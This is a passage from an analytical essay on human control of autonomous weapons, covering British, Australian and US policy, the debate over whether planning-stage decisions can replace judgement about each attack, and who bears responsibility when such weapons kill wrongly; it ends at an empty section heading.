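In 2018 Britain gave the CCW's expert group a paper on human–machine "touchpoints", the points in a weapon's life at which people can influence it. Delegates came to call its diagram the sunrise. According to Boardman and McNeish, the diagram's inner layer divides a weapon's life into six stages, the next gives examples of activities at each stage, and the outer one shows wider influences such as regulation and technical standards. They say that people may exert human control at these touchpoints or enable it. For example, an engineer who insists on a readable display enables control, while an officer who calls off a mission exerts it. Counting both can produce a large number of touchpoints even when most of them only prepare for the few at which somebody can stop an attack.

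In a later statement, the United Kingdom says it builds accountability into a weapon's concept, initial development, legal assessment, acceptance into service, and the decision to deploy it within a command structure and rules of engagement. Officials can drop a concept, lawyers can keep a weapon out of service, and commanders can refuse to deploy it or confine its use. The list ends at deployment and includes no decision about a particular attack. Another British document, a working paper on the human role in autonomous warfare, led Article 36 to worry that control might focus too heavily on early research and development. Britain calls the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes "essential" and opposes weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life cycle. But it also says that the level of involvement will vary with the context. A British commander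 could read that as requiring a person to approve every strike in a city but not strikes in mid-ocean.

Australia set out its "system of control" in a working paper that Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* lists among the documents of the expert group's 2019 session. In Australia's view, control comes from the whole set of measures a state applies, from design and legal review through training and rules of engagement to the use of the weapon. People can refuse at each layer. Reviewers can reject a weapon, trainers can decline to certify its crews, and the government can tighten the rules of engagement during a campaign.

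Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) presented this as a way to fill a gap. States have broad principles and performance metrics but usually lack the policy in between, which would say where in the process each principle applies and what legal standard the system has to meet there. Such a policy would make "reliable" a test that a weapon can fail. However, Australia had not yet published its own principles for responsible military AI, so part of the structure was still missing.

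The rules of engagement in such a system may require a human decision about each attack, though the concept doesn't depend on one. If control belongs to the system as a whole, a state can argue that strict testing and a narrow search area make up for having no human involved at the point of attack.

### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, is the most detailed of the three models and the only one with binding internal rules on who can refuse what.

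| Layer | Who acts | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Review before formal development | Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A design that leaves commanders no room for judgement, or that neglects risks to people and objects other than the target |
| Testing | The armed services, under standards from senior testing officials | A weapon that fails against an enemy who adapts, or a software change that weakens safety features |
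| Legal review | Lawyers, in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel | A weapon that would breach domestic or international law |
| Review before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman again | A weapon whose display, doctrine or training has not been shown to support human judgement |
| Command | Combatant commanders | Use that departs from the weapon's design, testing or approval |
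| Operation | Trained operators | Functions that the designers let them deactivate |

The senior officials must also review an approved weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This rule matters a great deal for software, because without it the approval would soon apply only to a version no longer in use.

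None of the people in the table has to decide about a particular target. The Pentagon instead uses such decisions to classify weapons. With a *semi-autonomous* weapon, an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks. The Pentagon says that a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group. Sari (2026) points out in a working paper that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human makes the selection. A weapon that can select and engage targets itself is autonomous and normally needs the senior reviews.

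The Pentagon's definitions are hard to reconcile with the claim that a target profile already contains the decision to attack. Under them, neither a commander who sends a munition to look for a certain type of radar nor the engineer who wrote its target profile has selected a target. A radar-homing munition can count as semi-autonomous if its crew has picked out one battery and follows procedures that make it likely that nothing else will be in view when the seeker switches on. It counts as autonomous if it is meant to hunt for any battery in the province. For that use, American officials substitute two senior reviews for the operator's selection, but they don't claim that the reviewers select the target.

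Through these reviews, the Pentagon aims to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it says expressly that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. That is a sensible military policy, but it requires somebody to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable. The directive also leaves open who determines what level of human judgement is "appropriate", as Human Rights Watch noted.

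It is hard to tell how many weapons the senior reviews have stopped. In 2023 Breaking Defense cited a Pentagon statement implying that no weapon had yet had to go through them. The outlet reasoned that either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to require review, or any such weapon had received a waiver. Later statements were more ambiguous. The waiver notices that Congress now requires may make the record clearer. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they must reach the defence committees within 30 days and give the Pentagon's reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

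On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and required it to review the policy every year. The memorandum makes commanders answerable for the lawful use of AI and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. It does not mention decisions about individual attacks. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether the Pentagon could analyse the risks properly in so short a time. Gallego warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might provoke such an incident to make the United States lose its foreign bases. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t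 Need an Overhaul* (2026) favoured updating the definitions and keeping their structure.

The same memorandum requires security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system on which American forces depend. The Arms Control Association reported that earlier in the year the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier's refusal was one of the few checks that did not depend on the chain of command, although there is a respectable case that a supplier should not be able to switch off an army's equipment in wartime. Most of the layers in the table belong to a single department, and the president can order that department to rewrite them in three months. Defenders of the institutional account have to explain why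 control that can change so quickly is as dependable as a fixed requirement that a person decide.

### Necessary layers and sufficient layers

"Humans exercise control throughout the life cycle" can mean two things. The *necessity claim* is that nobody can control an autonomous weapon unless other people have specified, tested and reviewed it properly and set rules for its use. The *sufficiency claim* is that doing all this well is enough for humans to control the weapon, even if nobody makes an engagement decision.

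Almost everyone accepts the necessity claim, including the campaigners. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, treats measures taken before use as essential but frames human control around people's role in decisions on specific attacks. The *International Law Studies* series belongs here too. It plays down the operator's power but still calls operators essential, and it leaves open what level of autonomy is appropriate for which use.

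The Netherlands comes closest to the sufficiency claim with its "wider loop" of control through planning. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this too permissive, though they think any single formula for all weapons will be either too permissive or too restrictive. The United States acts on something like the sufficiency claim without stating it. It will field a weapon that selects its own targets if senior officials approve, and it calls the result appropriate human judgement rather than human control. Australia's model leaves room for the claim because it locates control in the system as a whole. Britain is harder to place because it requires human involvement throughout the life cycle, a necessity claim about every stage, but has not said what that involvement must be when the weapon strikes.

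The depot strike shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the person who decides on the target, but Ekelhof's argument does not directly support either claim. A state that cites the argument to defend the sufficiency claim must also assume that nobody has to decide on the particular target, and air forces' planned strikes provide no evidence for that.

Even if jammed links and fast missiles make control in advance the only feasible kind, as Boardman and McNeish suggest, it may not be enough. A commander may also be able to use another weapon, or wait. Boardman and McNeish themselves say that meaningful human control requires the people who set controls in advance to account for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies that might arise.

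That condition suggests when the sufficiency claim could be true. Nurses in many countries give routine vaccines under standing orders, without a doctor deciding about each patient. This works for vaccines, though not for surgery, because the relevant differences between patients are few and known, so a doctor can list the exceptions beforehand. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles in open sea is similar to the vaccine case, because its designers and captain can foresee nearly everything that would count against firing. Having a person decide on each shot might add only delay.

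A munition that searches a populated province for a day is much closer to surgery, because circumstances can change after the planning is done. A battery may have moved next to a hospital, its crew may be trying to surrender, or the strike may no longer bring enough advantage to justify the harm. Better doctrine and stricter reviews can narrow the search or forbid the mission, but they can't establish whether any of these things has happened by the time the munition dives.

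## The objection that earlier decisions replace the decision to attack

Critics think that this gap between planning and strike defeats the sufficiency claim. Their argument has four steps:

1. The law of armed conflict requires a person to judge each attack.
2. That judgement depends on facts about the target and its surroundings at the time.
3. Designers, testers and writers of doctrine cannot know those facts, because they do their work months or years earlier and somewhere else.
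4. Their decisions therefore cannot do the work of a judgement about the attack, however good they are.

### What the law asks about each attack

Article 36 bases the legal requirement on the wording of Additional Protocol I. An attacker must aim at a *specific* military objective, and an object is a military objective only if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". These rules, like the duties to verify a target and to call off an unlawful attack, assume that a person is considering one objective under present conditions. Article 36 calls the idea that engineers could program this capacity into a machine "an abrogation of human legal agency".

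This argument applies however well a machine performs. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre asked what problem a further requirement of human control would solve if a future weapon could be used in full compliance with distinction and proportionality. Article 36 can answer that the law already requires human control. Anyone who thinks the law exists only to produce good outcomes for civilians will find that answer formalistic.

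Few governments dispute that a person has to judge. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW's expert group, accepts that commanders must make the legal judgements that distinction and proportionality require. But in March 2026 American delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Governments disagree about when the person must judge and what the judgement must be about.

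The chair of the expert group had asked whether indirect control, exercised before a weapon selects its target, could be enough. In a statement to the group's consultations in May 2025, Human Rights Watch replied that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". It argued that the value of parameters set in advance depends on their quality and declines the further ahead they are set. It gave the example of proportionality, which the user has to assess for a specific attack while the surroundings are changing.

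Proportionality, for example, is hard to settle in advance. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) describes it as a qualitative balancing test that needs moral reasoning. Suppose engineers program a munition to break off its dive if it detects more than five people near an air-defence battery. Whether five deaths would be excessive depends on the battery's military value at the time of the attack. It may be the last one covering a river crossing, or the attacking army may already have crossed elsewhere. Even if the engineers make the count accurate, they can't know in advance which will be true.

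### How area and time affect what a commander can know

In 2015 Article 36 named four things that reduce a user's control over a weapon that finds its own targets: longer operation, a wider area of operation, broader indicators of what counts as a target, and more people and objects in the area that fit those indicators. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how these combine.

Suppose that a commander launches a group of loitering munitions to search for armoured vehicles, with enough munitions to strike everything that they take for a target. Then:

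**expected mistaken strikes = arrivals × area × hours × chance of a false match**

"Arrivals" means the number of non-target objects, such as tractors and lorries, that enter each square kilometre per hour. This example assumes a value of 0.5 and that the munitions mistake 1% of such objects for armoured vehicles.

- **A search of 4 km² for half an hour:** 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01, or one mistaken strike in a hundred missions.
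- **A search of 100 km² for six hours:** 0.5 × 100 × 6 × 0.01 = 3 mistaken strikes in every mission.

The weapon, its software and its legal review are the same in both cases. The long mission covers an area 25 times larger and searches it for 12 times as long, so the commander should expect 300 times as many mistakes. If the mistakes are independent of each other, about 99% of the short missions will have none, compared with about 5% of the long ones. To make the long mission as safe as the short one, engineers would have to cut the false-match rate from one in a hundred to one in 30,000.

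Different people also set or estimate the four factors. Testers can estimate the false-match rate, at least for the conditions they tested. The commander sets the area and the hours. The arrival rate depends on the place and the day, and can jump if a road closes or a village flees. Nobody at the factory can estimate it, and a commander can do so only with recent knowledge of the area. This supports the critics' claim that designers lack the necessary facts, but a commander can partly compensate by limiting the search's area and duration.

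The formula leaves out objects already present at launch. At two per square kilometre, these would add 2 mistakes to the long search and 0.08 to the short one, more than the short search's arrivals contribute. But a commander can have 4 km² surveyed just before launch much more easily than 100 km². The formula also treats the false-match rate as fixed, although an enemy can raise it by spoofing the sensors, and one common model of tractor might cause a false match every time. Finally, it counts strikes rather than deaths, so hitting an empty trailer counts as much as hitting a full bus.

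Most seriously, the formula counts only false matches. A munition can correctly recognise an armoured vehicle that its user has no right to attack, because the crew is surrendering or because the strike would kill too many people nearby. If the false-match rate were zero, the formula would give zero for any area and any duration, but these unlawful strikes would still happen. The problem is worse for weapons that target people, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the law does not protect their targets, as Brehm points out in *Targeting people* (2019). The ICRC notes that there is no agreed way to surrender. Some states take a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A sensor may also struggle to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoulder it.

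Better recognition can therefore reduce one kind of error without limit but does not affect the other. The second kind becomes more likely the longer the search lasts, because crews have more time to surrender and civilians have more time to move next to a target.

### How much a single attack can include

If the law requires a judgement about each attack, what it demands of a commander depends on what counts as one attack. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, and it counts each time the weapon selects and strikes a person or object as a separate attack. On this view, a commander who launches munitions that could hit twenty vehicles would begin up to twenty attacks at once and would have to judge all of them beforehand.

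This reading creates a difficulty for Human Rights Watch's demand for a human decision "at the time of attack". If the attack begins at activation, a commander who decides then has met the demand, even if the munition strikes six hours later. The demand has force only if it limits the time between the human judgement and the strike, and someone then has to specify that limit.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disagrees with the ICRC about the timing of target verification. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and identifying the individual object. The duty concerns the specific object that will be struck. Nobody can identify that object before the system has found it, so a commander cannot complete the verification at launch. The proportionality assessment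 must also wait, because it presupposes a verified military objective.

This means that the law still requires something after the commander has finished, which seems to support the critics, but Sari does not infer that a human must do it. He divides the parts of the duty between operator and machine, and questions the ICRC's position that nobody may delegate a legal assessment to a machine. If the law allows a machine to complete the verification, the critics are right about the missing facts but wrong that a human must respond to them. The objection needs both claims, and the claim about facts is much easier to defend.

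*The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), by Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that counting each shot as an attack would rule out autonomous weapons, while counting each activation as one would permit almost any amount of autonomous activity. Kwik would instead count strikes that are close together in time and space as one attack. In an example from the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024), a commander's weapon fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks at noon, and at three o'clock it fires six shots at four tanks that guard a city's main routes. That makes thirteen attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and five by Kwik's method. The institute doesn't explain the five, but presumably the platoon counts as one attack because its tanks were together, and the tanks on separate roads count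 as four.

Article 36 also accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, such as a group of fighting vehicles in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the area grows, the commander knows less about it, and at some point a legal assessment stops being reasonable. Article 36 admits that the law alone does not fix that point, which leaves states room to allow larger areas to suit their weapons.

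That would undermine weapon reviews too. If a reviewer counts everything a weapon does between launch and landing as "an attack", a longer flight time broadens the definition, and the weapon can pass a test it ought to fail. Article 36 concludes that national reviews are not an adequate response by themselves. This is a good objection to an institutional account that relies on reviews to set the standard, but it is weaker against a state that has defined the limits of an attack beforehand.

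### The comparison with older weapons

Defenders reply that armies have always acted on earlier decisions. Horowitz and Scharre direct this reply at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want to restrict these weapons. In 2014 the group demanded that a commander be fully aware of the target area and have a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre answer that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that they could not recall a rock after launching it. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and nobody says that the pilot has lost control.

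Conditions at a target can change after a cruise missile is launched. The Tomahawk is subsonic and flies more than 500 miles along a pre-programmed route, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditor. A long flight therefore takes about an hour, during which a school party could arrive at the building. A strict rule that people must exercise control at the time of the strike would prohibit the Tomahawk as well as the loitering munition.

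These weapons differ, however, in what people have settled when they launch them:

| Weapon | What people have settled at launch | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile fired at a building | The individual target | Who is in or near the building on arrival |
| Missile fired at a distant aircraft | The individual aircraft | Whether the sensors identified it correctly |
| Artillery fired at a headquarters complex | An area that is itself a military objective | Where in the complex each shell lands |
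| Shell that senses vehicles as it descends | The type of target, the moment and a small patch of ground | Which vehicle it hits |
| Loitering munition over a province | The type of target, the area and the hours | Which object it hits, where and when |

For the weapons in the first two rows, as in the depot strike, somebody has judged the individual target. These weapons also provide evidence that a delay between judgement and strike is tolerable, at least for a target that cannot move or change its function quickly. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) offers a way to compare old and new weapons, by relating control over a projectile to the time between a decision and its consequences and to the uncertainties that could intervene. A Tomahawk aimed at a bunker has a long delay but few uncertainties, whereas a munition that searches for lorries has a long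 delay and many uncertainties.

The shell is a better precedent for the defenders. The United States cites the SMArt 155 artillery shell and the HARM anti-radar missile, which sense categories of target and guide themselves to them. A person using such weapons may choose a kind of vehicle or radar without choosing the individual one. According to the ICRC, even the treaty that bans cluster munitions exempts some similar weapons, namely munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. So states have not always required a person to pick out each object.

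But these precedents have tight limits. Suppose that a shell's submunitions scan three hectares for one minute. Multiplying area by time gives 0.0005 square-kilometre-hours, compared with 600 for the long search in the example above. Accepted use of such shells is weak evidence for accepting a search more than a million times larger. The comparison with older weapons gives grounds to reject a rule that every strike needs simultaneous human control, but it supports autonomous weapons only where their range of possible targets is about as narrow as that of weapons armies already use.

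### Whether a commander's limits amount to a decision

The more promising reply is that a commander who sets the area, hours and target profile has already made an engagement decision. The United States compares a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fired at the same ground. If the whole complex is a military objective, the commander has already judged everything the weapon could hit there, except any legally protected people.

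This is persuasive where the limits can replace a judgement about the target, which they can when nearly everything that fits the profile within the area will still be a lawful target when the weapon strikes. The ICRC similarly says that users should attack only targets whose legal status is likely to stay stable between activation and strike. For example, a warship will probably still be a military objective in an hour, but a requisitioned bus may not be.

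Limits on the use of radar-hunting munitions can let a commander judge the military advantage of a strike before launch while leaving the expected civilian harm uncertain. If a force launches the munitions as part of an attack on an enemy's whole air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the commander may assess the advantage of each strike in light of that larger attack. The commander can estimate this advantage before launch without knowing which radar each munition will find. But civilian harm depends on where the radar is when the munition strikes. In empty desert, the commander can be confident that harm will be low everywhere, whereas in a province full of towns, no single estimate holds for every place where a munition might strike.

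In a related proposal, *Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests that commanders make these earlier decisions more explicit by writing "advance control directives" before they deploy autonomous systems. The model is the directive in which a patient sets out wishes for future medical treatment. A commander's directive would at least record what the commander considered, which would help in assigning responsibility. The analogy is weaker on consent, because patients accept for themselves the risk that their instructions will fit the circumstances badly, whereas a commander's directive puts that risk on other people. A directive also cannot provide for circumstances that its writer did not foresee.

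The United States concedes this in part. It told the expert group that even a strike on an authorised target can count as "unintended" if the facts change significantly between authorisation and engagement, for example because the parties agree a ceasefire. On this view, a commander's decision can lapse if the facts change, which is most of what the critics argue about time.

Among the critics, Human Rights Watch agrees that "absolute human control is not required". Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) also accepts that people can use missile-defence systems with meaningful human control, because users understand what will trigger them and can control where and for how long they operate. Nobody approves each shot from such a system, so Article 36 accepts that limits set beforehand can sometimes be enough. It disagrees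 with the defenders about when they are enough.

The critics also support design duties alongside a judgement about the attack. Article 36 would welcome joint technical work on evaluation and training once a treaty exists. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the chair to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users. A commander can set sensible limits for a weapon only if someone understands it.

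The commander's reply is therefore a poor defence of control through design alone, because it gives the decisive judgement to someone who knows the area and the day of the attack, which engineers and reviewers do not. The objection succeeds against a state that bases its claim of human control on a tested target profile. It succeeds against an institutional account only if doctrine and command set limits so wide that no commander could judge what lies within them.

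Human Rights Watch doubts that states would keep to narrow limits. Defenders of cluster munitions often said that armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but armies repeatedly used them in cities and towns. This history is a reason to distrust assurances that autonomous weapons will stay in remote places, but it doesn't show that a commander who keeps one there lacks control. The same objection would apply to any weapon that is lawful in some places and not in others.

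### When a later decision is a worse one

Defenders can still argue that planners have more time to think than operators do. Horowitz and Scharre observe that soldiers who storm a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. Human Rights Watch admits that a kill switch's value depends on how long the operator has to use it.

The reply shows that being present at the strike does not guarantee good judgement. It doesn't show that an earlier decision can make up for poor judgement at the strike, because the two decisions depend on different knowledge. Planners know the target's value, the intelligence about it and the legal requirements. Only somebody who observes the target shortly before the strike can learn that an ambulance has just pulled up beside it. An operator with a poor display and three seconds may miss the ambulance, but a planner who finished work the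 day before cannot notice it. Attackers need both kinds of knowledge under the law. According to the ICRC, they must gather and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

The shortage of time also depends partly on which weapon a force chooses. The ICRC argues that a force can't excuse a missing precaution by pointing to the speed of the weapon it chose. If it could feasibly have used another weapon that let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require it to use that one. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has no slower option, but a headquarters that sends munitions to search a province for six hours often has one, such as having them report what they find and wait for an answer.

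## The objection that shared control leaves nobody responsible

Even a commander who limits the weapon's search area and operating time will sometimes kill the wrong person, and then somebody has to answer for the death. Two of the eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the members of the CCW adopted in November 2019 deal with this. Under one, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The other relies on a responsible chain of human command and control. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), which Richard Moyes wrote the same month, warned that such a chain can be intact even though nobody in it is responsible in any useful sense.

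### Accountability without responsibility

Moyes distinguishes being *accountable* from being *reasonably responsible*. Commanders are accountable because of their office. The state that gave them authority can make them explain what happened and can punish them. But they may not be reasonably responsible for an outcome if the institution let the weapon operate with "excessive scope for action". A major who signs the launch order for a week-long search of a province is accountable for every strike, but it is much harder to say that the major is reasonably responsible for a strike on the fifth day against an object that nobody on the staff knew existed.

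Moyes expects this gap to widen slowly, as each new system changes what people think they can fairly ask of a commander, until responsibility and accountability are so widely distributed "that neither really fall anywhere at all". He sees British and Australian working papers heading in this direction, and complains that they absorb the problem into a broad system of bureaucratic mechanisms, "none of which actually answer the central questions".

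That is a little harsh, because both governments list stages at which somebody can refuse a weapon, which partly answers the question of who controls it. But the lists don't establish who is responsible for a death after everyone has agreed to the weapon. Moyes presents the drift as a risk and gives no example of an armed force in which it has happened.

Moyes reads the guiding principles as implying that accountability gaps come from faulty human management structures and not from technology as such. He sees some merit in this, although many campaigners say that autonomous weapons would necessarily create such a gap. He traces his own concern to human management too, because people authorise a weapon to do more than its commander can answer for. He thereby concedes a good deal to defenders of distributed control, since better management could then close the gap.

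### How responsibility gets lost

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the underlying difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, because he thought both distort what responsibility means. He asked instead what each person caused and whether they did it willingly. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software, which large teams build partly from other people's code. She added that people excuse harm by blaming the computer and by treating bugs as inevitable.

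Many hands can hide responsibility even when no machine is involved. The *responsibility gap* is a separate problem, which arises when a machine makes a choice that no human made. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow considers who might be responsible and rules out each candidate:

- **The programmers** are not responsible if they warned of the risk. In any case, a system that learns from experience will make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
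- **The commander** would be responsible if the weapon were merely inaccurate, like long-range artillery. But if it really chooses its own targets, the commander did not control the choice.
- **The machine** cannot be responsible because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be blamed. He thinks a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because that is the minimum respect owed to the enemy. Using these weapons would therefore wrong either the people they kill or the officer who takes the blame.

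However, Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than his title suggests. He has in mind machines with something like beliefs and values, and says that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no new ethical questions. A munition that dives on anything matching a stored radar signal is much closer to these existing weapons. An essay published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre goes further and argues that, for the autonomous weapons most people imagine, at least one person can usually be held responsible for a war crime. It concedes that responsibility for some accidents is less clear, but rejects this as a reason to prefer guns and missiles.

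Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a *moral crumple zone* takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the plant running. A presidential commission recognised these systemic problems, but it also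 wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish argues that people with more power over the plant received less of the blame, though she does not deny that the operators made mistakes.

She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

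### A death without carelessness

An invented case shows how these problems could affect distributed control. Suppose engineers train the radar-hunting munition to recognise one type of air-defence radar. In trials it mistakes one civilian radar in 500 for its target, and the engineers state this prominently in the manual. A legal reviewer approves it for sparsely populated areas only. A commander reads the manual and the legal review, chooses a valley that a drone surveyed that morning, and limits the search to two hours. Staff estimate that a civilian radar will enter such a valley on one mission in twenty. The operator launches the munition and can abort its dive at first, but then the enemy jams the link, which everybody knew might happen. Two meteorologists then drive a mobile weather radar into the valley to follow a storm. The munition mistakes it for an air-defence radar and kills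 one of the meteorologists.

On these figures, the risk of hitting a civilian radar was 1/20 × 1/500, or one in 10,000 missions. The engineers disclosed the fault, the reviewer restricted the weapon's use, the commander followed the restriction, and the operator could not stop the dive. Each can account for part of what happened, but it seems nobody is to blame for the death.

This alone is a weak argument against autonomous weapons. If a shepherd walks under an artillery shell already in flight, the gunners may be equally blameless. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in every war. He objects only to weapons that make it *typically* impossible to hold people responsible for the casualties.

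But an armed force that repeats the mission 10,000 times should expect about one such strike. Although no single commander had reason to expect a death, the official who authorised the munition's general use did, without knowing who would die. That official chose a level of risk and can be asked to defend it. Investigators who begin with the launch and work outwards may never reach them.

A small change to the story produces a worse organisation. The engineers now tolerate one false match in fifty, because they expect lawyers to restrict the weapon. The reviewer permits its use in busier areas, because an operator can abort. The commander trusts the review and picks a valley that civilian radars enter on one mission in five. The operator assumes that the commander has checked everything. The risk is now one in 250, forty times higher than before, and nobody has judged whether the whole arrangement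 is safe. People in large organisations have to rely on their colleagues, so none of this is obviously negligent. It is the kind of management failure that Moyes describes. The managerial remedy is to give one officer the duty to examine the combined risk, the documents needed to do so, and the power to refuse.

### What a commander can answer for

The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands both the system and their own moral role, and it would lead to that officer. In the careful version of the case, it leads to the commander, who knew the false-match rate and accepted responsibility for the mission. Tracing identifies somebody who can explain the decision, but that person may not have done anything wrong.

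In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but argues that commanders have it. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in any of them without the order. The commander in the valley did not control the meteorologist's death, because in most similar situations the van would not have come or the munition would have ignored it. The commander did control a broader outcome, which Himmelreich calls a *probabilistic outcome*, that the munition might strike something or nothing. The commander can therefore be responsible for taking the risk without having controlled how it turned out.

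Himmelreich supports this with two examples. In one, a killer uses a machine that picks one of two captives at random and kills that person. The killer doesn't control which of them dies but is plainly responsible. In the other, the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The leader may deserve no blame but still has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being *answerable*. Blame depends on further facts, such as the evidence available and whether the leader was reckless.

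This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can answer for a machine's mistakes, but it is much less useful as a standard of human control. A commander who sends munitions over an entire province for a week controls whether they might strike something just as fully as one who sends them over a small valley for two hours. Himmelreich can rightly say that the wider search is a worse risk and therefore easier to condemn. But then the two commanders differ only in how well they used their control, and a government could credit both with the same "control" in its official documents.

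Himmelreich's model is also simpler than an actual army. It concerns one commander giving orders, and it assumes that commanders at the same level have separate areas of control, so no second commander could have ordered the same strike. Under distributed control, engineers, reviewers, commanders and operators all help to shape a single strike. Himmelreich acknowledges that he has not settled what difference a complex military organisation makes, so Thompson's problem remains unsolved.

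Military law handles part of this problem by making superiors answer for their subordinates. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, proposes this doctrine as a model for meaningful human control. Under it, commanders can be guilty of crimes by troops under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits machines imperfectly, because a munition cannot commit a crime for its commander to answer for, and punishing the munition would be pointless. Other doctrines may help. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that law has long dealt with people who direct others to do harm, and that legal scholars have begun to adapt these rules to autonomous weapons.

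The most useful part of command responsibility is the "should have known" standard, which makes ignorance a poor excuse for an officer who could have read the test report. It would hold the commander responsible in the careless version of the case, who never asked about the false-match rate, but not the careful commander, who probably should not be held responsible. The US Army's rule that commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do would make both accountable. But that rule assigns accountability by office, so it may punish a person who had no better option.

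### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another proposal, made by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard in 2022, is that a person could volunteer, before a weapon is used, to accept responsibility for anything it does that nobody could predict or intend. They call this a *moral gambit*. As Chomanski explains in *A Moral Bind?* (2023), they would allow an autonomous weapon only if a human has accepted this responsibility, and they add institutional safeguards. For example, the people who take the gambit would need to understand the technology and the place where it will be used, and the organisation would have to keep its processes traceable.

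Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only for non-lethal autonomous weapons, so it offers little help to states that want to use lethal ones. They argue that with lethal weapons, a person would be gambling with other people's lives. They classify weapons by purpose, so one intended only to disable equipment could qualify, provided its makers and users had reduced the risk of deaths as far as possible. The Pentagon's directive sets a looser standard than theirs.

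The gambit also depends on a free choice, and Taddeo and Blanchard insist that nobody can impose it or attach it to a rank. This would be hard to guarantee in an army, where an officer who declines may lose a promotion to one who accepts. Even when the choice is free, accepting blame does not give an officer more knowledge or power. An officer who sincerely accepts the blame for the valley mission is no more likely to notice the weather radar than one who does not.

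Accepting responsibility in advance could even make people less careful. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will let these systems become a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. Such a commander could sign for every unforeseen outcome in a minute, without thinking about the particular place where the weapon will be used.

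### Duties for states and companies

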